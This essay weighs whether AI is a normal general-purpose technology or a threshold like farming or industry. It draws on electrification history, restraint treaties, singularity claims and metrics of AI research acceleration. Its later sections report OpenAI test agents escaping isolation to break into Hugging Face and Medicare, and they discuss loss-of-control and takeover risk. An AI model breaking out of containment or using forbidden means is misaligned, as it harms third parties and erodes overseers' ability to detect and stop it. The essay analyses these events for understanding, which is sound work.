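Economists call a technology general-purpose if it has many uses, keeps improving and makes other inventions possible. Garfinkel (2023) argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is becoming one, like electricity and the computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but very gradually and at different times in different places, because many obstacles slow them. If AI follows this pattern, people will probably have decades to adapt.

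But Garfinkel thinks AI could also belong to a much rarer class. If it replaces human labour in most work, the closest comparisons would be the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. The two classes are easy to confuse. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) found that some writers used "transformative AI" for a change on the scale of electricity, while others meant something far more drastic.

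Technologies differ in how much they speed up further invention. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) point out that the light bulb raised productivity only until everyone had one, while an instrument like the microscope has a longer effect because people use it to make further discoveries. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the invention of a new method of invention, and that rapid growth came only later. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) describes AI as likely to be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention, but still predicts that its full effects will take time.

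Holden Karnofsky's essay series *The Most Important Century* (2021) relies on the rarer class of transition, with the whole history of economic growth as its evidence. Growth of a few per cent a year seems normal to people alive today, but it is far faster than growth in farming societies, and it can't last. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10⁷⁰ times its present size in about 8,100 years, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Karnofsky infers that the present is a very unusual period, and that AI able to automate science could bring another acceleration in growth this century.

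The arithmetic shows that present growth must end, but not whether it will end in a slowdown or an explosion, or when in the next few thousand years. The claim about this century comes from forecasts of AI. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson looked for a pattern in the history itself. He found that the farming economy had grown about 100 times as fast as the foraging economy, and the industrial economy about 100 times as fast as the farming one. Another such jump would produce an economy that doubled within days. Hanson said the pattern only weakly suggested this, and two jumps are very little to extrapolate from.

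Even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison for AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscles, people could still work with their brains, but if machines replace brains too, it is unclear what people will do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* sees more continuity, arguing that the singularity began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution and turned out far messier than anyone could have foreseen.

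### How factories adopted electricity

The best-documented case of gradual change is the electric motor, which Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet made the economy much more productive.

| Year | Electric power in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1881–82 | Thomas Edison's first central power station begins to supply New York |
| 1883 | A factory probably uses an electric motor to drive its machines for the first time |
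| 1899 | Electric motors supply less than 5% of factory power, and 3% of homes have electric light |
| 1919 | Electric motors supply just over half of factory power |
| 1929 | Electric motors supply nearly 80% of factory power |

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how manufacturers who switched to electricity at first replaced only the engine. In 1895 a professor visiting a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found electric motors in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the same kind of shafts and belts.

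Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine a motor of its own. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of lining them up under a shaft. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings and change one department without stopping the others. Output per hour of work in American manufacturing rose by 72% between 1919 and 1929, according to Devine's figures. It had risen by 87% over the previous forty years.

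David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why this took so long. Many old factories still worked, and tearing them down wasn't profitable. Electricity also stayed fairly expensive until regional power companies cut their prices after about 1914, helped by new rules that freed them from control by town governments. Electricity was only one cause of the surge. War and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganise work just when motors made it possible.

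The forty-year delay was not inherent in the technology either. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of that decade its factories used electricity about as much as American ones, because a latecomer could adopt a method that others had already worked out. David and Wright also warn against projecting the motor's history onto later technologies. By the late 1980s, computers had spread about as far through American businesses as electricity had through American factories at the start of the century, but they think the resemblance could easily be a coincidence. People could learn from history that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not when the gains would come, or whether they would.

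### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, draw a broader lesson from electricity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and see it as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic new policies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four steps: companies develop a model, they turn it into products, users learn what the products are good for, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each step can only happen so fast. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they say that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when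 they develop it, which gives society many chances to shape the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that AI adoption is slower than it looks. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included dictating notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of the gap between having access to AI and using it than of how fast people are adopting AI now.

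Narayanan and Kapoor's other example is a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of what AI would be like by 2026. They call his technical predictions eerily accurate but say he was mostly wrong about how AI would affect society, which he has conceded. This supports their claim that AI's capabilities are a poor guide to its social effects. But it isn't a reason for complacency, because Kokotajlo, who was right about the technology, also expects it to start improving itself.

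The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that it resembles past technologies. Gradual change can still be revolutionary. Farming took about three thousand years to spread across Europe, but it changed almost everything about how people lived there.

The claim that risks arise at deployment also looks weaker than it did in 2025. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that isolating a test properly is an ordinary engineering problem, and that regulators can require it, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. That would be fair, but they would be conceding that people need to watch development as well as deployment.

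Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control advanced AI even if they fail to align it, and that this isn't especially hard. They acknowledge that their arguments about safety and the economy have little in common, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. The history of the electric motor is evidence only about the economy, because motors can't make plans and factory owners never faced a comparable problem of control.

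### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The main reason to think AI will spread faster than electric motors did is that it might be able to redesign the factory around it, which a motor could not do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave an example in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). He said that he went on paternity leave in November 2025 and returned in late February to find that some colleagues had stopped writing code altogether, because a new model had become good enough for them to set it tasks and check the results. He said that working practices at Anthropic now change radically every three or four months.

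Some of the delays that David and Wright describe would be shorter for AI. Companies deliver AI over the internet to computers that customers already own, so nobody has to build a new grid first, though AI companies do need data centres. Replacing a program is often cheaper than replacing a building. An AI agent can also convert old files, write instructions for staff and suggest how to reorganise a department.

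Other delays would remain. Suppose that adopting electricity had taken 40 years because of four consecutive ten-year delays: building the supply, waiting for old equipment to wear out, learning to reorganise the work, and changing laws and training. If AI cut the first three by 90% but not the fourth, the total would fall to 13 years, which is much quicker than electrification but still not a matter of months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving AI's design can't remove these outside obstacles, even if AI does the improving. They add that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI does come to improve itself.

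Clark's experience is also unusual because his company makes the model, writes a lot of software and employs people who are eager to use AI. Few hospitals or tax offices are like that. But the fast version of the tipping-point argument requires AI to spread through only a few companies at first, and it seems to be spreading fastest in those companies. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay most of the economic effects of an intelligence explosion without preventing the explosion itself.

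### Technologies that nobody stopped

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that people have rarely kept a useful technology from spreading. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he describes history as a series of waves in which technologies become cheaper, better and more common. Rulers and guilds tried to hold some of them back. Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine, and Japan largely closed itself to foreigners for more than two centuries, but the machines eventually spread and Japan opened. Suleyman infers that AI will be extremely hard to contain, but he insists that people must find a way and proposes measures such as audits and controls on advanced chips.

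His examples show that bans tend to fail eventually, but a ban can still matter if it lasts long enough. Japan's isolation lasted for many generations, and someone who wants ten more years to work on AI safety needs a ban to last only that long.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, is more concerned with the control people give up willingly. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that people will lose control of AGI or give it away by default. Like Kulveit and colleagues, he expects competition to push people into delegating more and more, until a chief executive does little more than approve her AI's advice. At that point, Aguirre says, people would be unable to turn the systems off, just as they can't turn off the oil companies or the internet today.

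As with power grids, though, people have kept some control over an oil industry they can't do without. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to break up Standard Oil, which had dominated American refining, and in the 1970s several governments took over the foreign oil companies in their countries.

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is more hopeful. The title comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei treats powerful AI as a dangerous stage that humanity can get through if it acts carefully. He thought trying to stop or greatly slow the technology was futile because others would continue developing it, but by September he was calling for the industry to coordinate its pace.

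Amodei's adolescence metaphor makes survival sound more likely than the evidence allows. People know that most adolescents grow up because they have seen billions do so, but nobody has seen a civilisation go through the stage he describes. His hope therefore has to rest on the specific safeguards he proposes, not on the metaphor.

### Three cases of restraint

People have sometimes held a technology back for decades. Common examples are nuclear weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning, which differ in ways that matter for AI.

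| | Nuclear weapons | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Human cloning | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very high | Moderate | Fairly low | Very high to develop, low to copy |
| Visibility | High for large plants, lower for small ones | High, since the chemicals show up in the air | Low until someone announces a birth | High for data centres, low for what runs on them |
| Substitutes | Protection by a nuclear-armed ally | Other chemicals | Other fertility treatments | More limited AI, for many uses |
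| Number of actors | Dozens of states with the means | A small number of large producers | Many laboratories | A few companies now, more as costs fall |

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Most countries later signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty has been much better at limiting which countries have these weapons than how many exist, and the world's stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s.

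A similar treaty for AI could keep the most capable models from terrorists and reckless governments. But it would leave those models with a few companies or states, so it would do little about misaligned AI in their hands or about a small group that used obedient AI to rule everyone else. It would also be harder to enforce after a theft, because the thief could run as many copies of the model as their computers allow, while a stolen warhead can't be copied.

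Aguirre draws his hope from the end of the nuclear arms race. He says the United States and the Soviet Union made major agreements to reduce their weapons after realising that nuclear war would be disastrous even for an attacker who met no retaliation, because the smoke would chill the planet. He wants countries to see the AI race in the same way. His account may overstate the effect of that realisation, since the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to cut its arsenal and a new leader who wanted to. The superpowers had also seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima, whereas a government leading the AI race might still believe it could win safely.

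The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, is the most successful of the three. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Every country eventually joined the treaty. Producers could switch to other chemicals, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. When emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China by sampling the air, and emissions then fell.

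A secret training run leaves no such trace in the air, though a very large one needs a lot of electricity and chips, which governments can track. As a substitute, Aguirre proposes powerful AI tools that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a tool might be enough for a hospital that wants faster diagnoses, but a company or army that wants to beat a rival would be harder to satisfy, because the tool may lack the feature needed to win.

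Bans on human cloning appear to have held, but hardly anyone wants the technology. Many countries introduced them after Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and nobody is known to have cloned a person. The bans have faced little pressure because a country without human clones does not fall behind in trade or war. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had helped to create the first gene-edited babies, a step that most of his colleagues opposed. A small team was enough to do this, and the public learned of it only afterwards.

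These cases suggest that restraint on AI would be easiest while the most advanced systems still require enormous data centres, because there are few actors to persuade and large facilities to inspect. It would get harder as training became cheaper. The comparison is weakest on the incentive to cheat, which is much stronger for AI than it was for CFCs in spray cans or human cloning.

### Which cases people choose

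Suleyman cites a list of 24 general-purpose technologies, from farming to the internet, as evidence that such technologies spread. But one standard criterion for a general-purpose technology is that people can apply it very widely, so any technology that somebody suppressed early would never have made the list. David and Wright also worry that economists have put too many technologies on such lists. A better test would take all the technologies that people seriously tried to restrain and count how many spread, but nobody has a complete list of those.

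Lists of cases where restraint worked have the opposite bias, because they tend to omit the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then violated it for years with a huge secret programme. The convention had no inspectors, and biological laboratories are easy to hide. AI research looks more like biology than refrigerant manufacturing in how easily it can be hidden.

A record of technologies turning out well can also mislead. Trajtenberg (2017) observes in *AI as the next GPT* that dismal prophecies about great technological advances rarely come true. But if each of Suleyman's 24 technologies had carried a 10% chance of permanent disaster, there would have been an 8% chance that all of them turned out well. If the transitions to farming and industry had each carried a 50% chance, there would have been a 25% chance that both turned out well. And if a technology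 had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so the survivors' record always makes the risk look lower than it was.

Earlier transitions also look better for humanity as a whole than for many of the people who lived through them. Farmers took over land that foragers had used for thousands of years, and industrial powers conquered much of Africa and Asia in the nineteenth century. The foragers and the conquered peoples lost their say over their own future to people who had adopted a technology first. These cases are closer precedents than the electric motor for the worry that a small group will use AI to dominate everyone else.

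### Tools and agents

The most radical objection to these comparisons is that AI can act by itself. Aguirre points out that a car or a toaster is controllable by design, and that if it does something unwanted, it is broken. Engineers who build a better aeroplane also understand flight better, but developers train AI models without fully understanding how they work, and a more capable model can be no easier to understand. Clark compares AI that designs its own successor to a 3D printer that prints an improved version of its own parts without help, and says that no such technology has ever existed. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species, and think that it will remain a tool.

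If AI is more like an agent than a tool, history still offers comparisons, because people have always delegated work to others who had aims of their own. The rulers of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from far away, called mamluks, and trained them as soldiers, expecting them to be loyal because they had no local family or allies. In 1250 the mamluks killed the sultan and took power, which they held for more than 250 years. But most armies do not overthrow their governments, and most employees do not take over their companies. People have learned to reduce the danger by dividing authority, keeping accounts and letting one group check another.

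Those methods developed among people who thought at roughly the same speed. Aguirre asks readers to imagine a chief executive whose staff works a hundred times as fast as she does. In one of her working days, they would do about five months of work at her pace. She could set their goals in the morning, but by evening they would have made far more decisions than she could review. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that human ability has never depended on biology alone, and that people will have AI tools to help them keep up. The chief executive could use an AI system to audit her staff's work, but she would then need some way to know that the auditor was reliable.

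## How anyone could tell that the threshold is near

Nobody can use history to date the threshold, so people who say that it is near or already past have to rely on evidence about AI itself. They also mean different things by "the threshold". A new result in mathematics may show that AI has reached a higher level of ability, but it is weak evidence about whether governments still have time to act.

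### Who says it is near, and in which sense

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is about the start of self-reinforcing change, although "event horizon", the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, suggests that it is too late to turn back. Altman calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is hard to reconcile with having just crossed a boundary. And he recommends solving the alignment problem first, which would make little sense if nobody could change the outcome.

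Elon Musk had used the same image four months earlier, writing that "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In July 2026 both men said that the world was now in the singularity, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026). The word usually refers to the start of the loop. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* defines it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, but adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the world was only in the "foothills" of the singularity.

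Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", by which he mainly meant a level of capability, as quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had said that he had found a proof with the help of Claude. *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that it has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI can soon automate AI research because that research is much less intellectually demanding than this proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).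 That doesn't quite follow, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while AI research also needs experiments, computing power and judgement about what is worth trying.

Wang also gave a rough deadline, writing that "How humanity acts over the next year will have great consequence". Common Dreams reports a similar warning from Geoffrey Hinton that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. But Hinton also said, in an interview quoted in TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off*, "My gut is that we're still in control."

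Paul Christiano, who described scenarios of gradual failure in 2019, has estimated the probability of losing control. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and said that the numbers did not come from a precise model. In November he said the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He cited hundreds of new mathematical results from AI and a METR study of Anthropic. His estimate may have risen less than the headline suggests, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms.

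Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His figure isn't comparable with Christiano's, because people could lose control without dying out. Semafor also doesn't say what period his estimate covers.

Many critics of the argument dispute its claim about AI's capabilities. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the software, Common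 Dreams reports. Even if all three are right, people could lose control slowly by relying on AI that is less capable than they are.

Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, challenges the claim about the loop instead. He accepts that some programs improve parts of themselves, but says nobody has shown that these improvements can sustain one another without human direction. He compares AI researchers to chemists who can make many components of a living cell but can't assemble one that works. The comparison is a useful warning against treating several partial successes as a complete loop. But AI tools already help people build the next AI system, while a half-built cell doesn't help a chemist finish it.

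### What the speakers stand to gain and what they know

Altman, Musk and Wang run companies, or parts of companies, that benefit when investors believe superintelligence is close. The statistician Will Fithian, quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. Wang's defence is that Meta delayed its Muse model for months and that Mark Zuckerberg has asked every laboratory to use most of its computing power for customers rather than for self-improvement.

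Christiano's position is more awkward for his organisation. Speaking as a private citizen, he said in an interview that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now because their security is too weak to prevent theft. Sceptics can have interests too. LeCun, for example, left Meta to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

These interests are a reason to look for evidence that the speaker doesn't control and to ask whether the speaker's expertise covers the claim, but they don't make the claim false. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, but that expertise doesn't extend to whether Congress can pass a useful law within a year. Klainerman can judge the value of a proof better than almost anyone, but he has no comparable experience of training AI models.

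### A deadline from 1993

Vinge's 1993 essay is an earlier test of such claims. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. GPT-4 came out that year and was impressive, but it was not superhuman in the sense he meant. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been predicting intelligent machines for decades. In 1965, for example, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge also gave a range of dates, 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended.

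He also said that if he was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would level off because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Few of today's statements include a test like this. Without one, a speaker can always say that the threshold is still a year or two away.

Simon's failed forecast is only weak evidence against later ones, since the programs he had helped write could do far less than today's AI. But it suggests that knowing a lot about computers doesn't make someone good at predicting when a threshold will be reached.

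### Warning signs in lakes and climates

Ecologists and climate scientists have tried to detect thresholds without relying on intuition. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues explained that many systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

The two-state equation used earlier for a lake, dx/dt = h + x − x³, shows why. Close to a stable state, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1. When the outside push *h* is 0, the clear lake rests at *x* = −1 and the rate is 2. When *h* is 0.38, just short of the threshold, the lake rests at about −0.63 and the rate falls to 0.19. Disturbances then last longer and pile up, so the lake's state varies more widely. Autocorrelation, the resemblance between each measurement and the one before it, also rises because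 more of the last disturbance remains.

| Outside push *h* | Time for half of a disturbance to fade | Variance, compared with *h* = 0 | Correlation between measurements one unit of time apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 0.81 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| 0.38 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the increase in variance comes very close to the threshold. The variance only slightly more than doubles between *h* = 0 and *h* = 0.30, which is more than three-quarters of the way there.

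The method has worked in a real lake. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a small American lake until its food web changed, and compared it with a nearby lake they left alone. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

Looking for slowing down has also missed large changes. In *Tipping points* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen looked for it before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age and did not find it. They concluded that random disturbances had probably pushed the climate from one state to another while its stability stayed the same, which would leave no slowing down to detect.

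Warning signals can also give false alarms. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold and picked out the few that collapsed by chance. These often seemed to have given a warning. Studying only famous collapses therefore makes the signals look more reliable than they are.

Even a real signal may not give a useful date. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used such signals to estimate that the Atlantic current system would collapse around the middle of this century. In 2024 Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues varied the data and assumptions and got dates from 2050 to beyond the year 8000.

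### Why these signals are hard to use for AI

The method needs a system that stays near a resting state, so that researchers can see how it returns after a disturbance. AI capability rises every year because companies add computing power, money and staff, so it has no resting state to return to after an unusually good or bad model.

There are also too few measurements of AI, whereas a lake sensor can take ten in an hour. With ten results from successive leading models, chance alone would typically shift the estimated correlation by about 0.3, as much as the whole rise in the table between *h* = 0 and *h* = 0.30. Developers also change how they train models, and testers replace tests that have become too easy, so two results a year apart may not measure quite the same thing.

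Measuring recovery time fits the slow version of the argument better. A hospital could switch off its AI for a day every six months and record how long staff take to restore normal service. If that time rose from one hour to three and then to twelve, the hospital would be losing its ability to recover, even if everything worked perfectly between drills. But a drill can test only one organisation at a time, and the hospital's suppliers would still be using their AI.

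### Telling a threshold from a steady trend

For the fast version, the obvious thing to measure is the pace of progress, which a strengthening loop should keep raising. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 and then stayed at roughly the new pace instead of continuing to accelerate.

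METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete has become less useful. METR said in May 2026 that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model can do nearly everything in the test, its score could be 20 hours or 200 depending on a few tasks, so the measure could miss an acceleration when it mattered most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

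Public models may not show the fastest progress, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. Its central estimate, based on Anthropic's own index, was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI's help with the research.

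This is the best evidence so far that the loop is speeding up research, but it has serious limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up.

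Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be true, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

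The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. But a company can set such a threshold wherever it likes, and crossing it doesn't mean that progress will sustain itself.

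A doubled pace could be a one-time increase, after which progress continues steadily at the new rate. The table uses invented numbers to show how long it can take to tell this from a loop. It lists the points an index gains in each half-year if the pace stays the same, if it doubles once, or if each gain is a third larger than the last.

| Half-year | Steady trend | Pace doubles once | Self-reinforcing loop |
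|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2nd | 7.5 | 15 | 10 |
| 3rd | 7.5 | 15 | 13.3 |
| 4th | 7.5 | 15 | 17.8 |
| 5th | 7.5 | 15 | 23.7 |

After two years, the single doubling has produced a gain of 52.5 points and the loop only 48.6, so comparing the totals would wrongly identify the doubling as the runaway. The loop is the runaway because its pace is still rising, but METR has only about a year of faster progress at Anthropic from which to judge whether the pace there is still rising too.

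### Indicators of onset

Chan and colleagues want companies to report two kinds of evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun: the share of research contributions that AI makes, and the pace of progress, including improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. They acknowledge that nobody has yet defined the onset precisely.

Their account of *r* suggests defining the threshold, when AI does all the research, as the point past which progress would accelerate even if a company stopped adding computing power and staff. The usual measures would then behave as follows.

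| Measure, with computing power and staff held constant | Before the threshold | At the threshold | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain on Epoch's index | Shrinks | Stays the same | Grows |
| Time for METR's task length to double | Gets longer | Stays the same | Gets shorter, until the test runs out of hard tasks |
| Yearly percentage cut in the computing power needed for a given result | Shrinks | Stays the same | Grows |
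| Share of research that AI does | Can already be high | No agreed value | Probably close to all of it |

Companies add computing power every year, which can make progress look steady or even faster when the loop is still weak. Epoch's 14 to 15 points a year could therefore occur well below the threshold. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how each company divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI to do research, but companies keep most of that private.

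*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures, some of which concern control of AI more than the speed of progress. Companies would record how often AI tries to undermine their research, how many defects its work contains, and which actions it may take without a person's approval. The measures are more informative together. For example, it would be worrying if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more defects, even if progress had not accelerated.

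But nobody has agreed on the level at which these figures should cause alarm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of these figures without proposing a level at which they would limit automation. Setting a level in advance would make it harder for a company to dismiss each increase as small.

In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers also named milestones that would change their minds. They mentioned coding ability most often. One participant wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, and another wanted to see a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity. Two mentioned companies keeping their best models to themselves to gain an advantage in research. That sign would be hard to interpret, because a company might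 also hold a model back for safety.

### What the Hugging Face break-in shows

Altman's remark about being in the singularity came days after OpenAI disclosed that agents from an isolated security test had broken into Hugging Face. Some people treated the break-in as proof that he was right.

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that OpenAI's control of its agents was weak, because their isolation failed and Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and Fortune. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible.

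OpenAI then stopped the agents, so the incident isn't by itself evidence of an irreversible loss of control. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that AI escaping its test and getting out of control would be only one part of the singularity. The other part would be AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The agents were pursuing a task that people had given them. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) also rejects Altman's claim.

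But people could lose control of AI even if it had no goals of its own, because an agent that pursues an assigned task by forbidden means could still do lasting harm. It matters more whether people can shut the agent down, as they could in July. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their developers' computers, where switching them off would be much harder.

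The break-in is weaker evidence that the threshold is near if it was likely to happen anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the threshold is near, and that such a break-in is twice as likely if it is near as if it isn't. The break-in should raise their estimate to about 18%. If careless testing would have led to a break-in in either case, the estimate should hardly change. Further incidents with the same cause should also change it less than the first.

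The fact that OpenAI stopped the agents may be less reassuring than it seems, because people can count only the incidents that someone discovers. The known cases will therefore always make control look better than it is. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare break-in in June, compared with about a week for Hugging Face. Two cases are too few to show a trend. If developers published how long detection took for every incident, and whether the first attempt at a shutdown worked, outsiders could see whether control was getting weaker.
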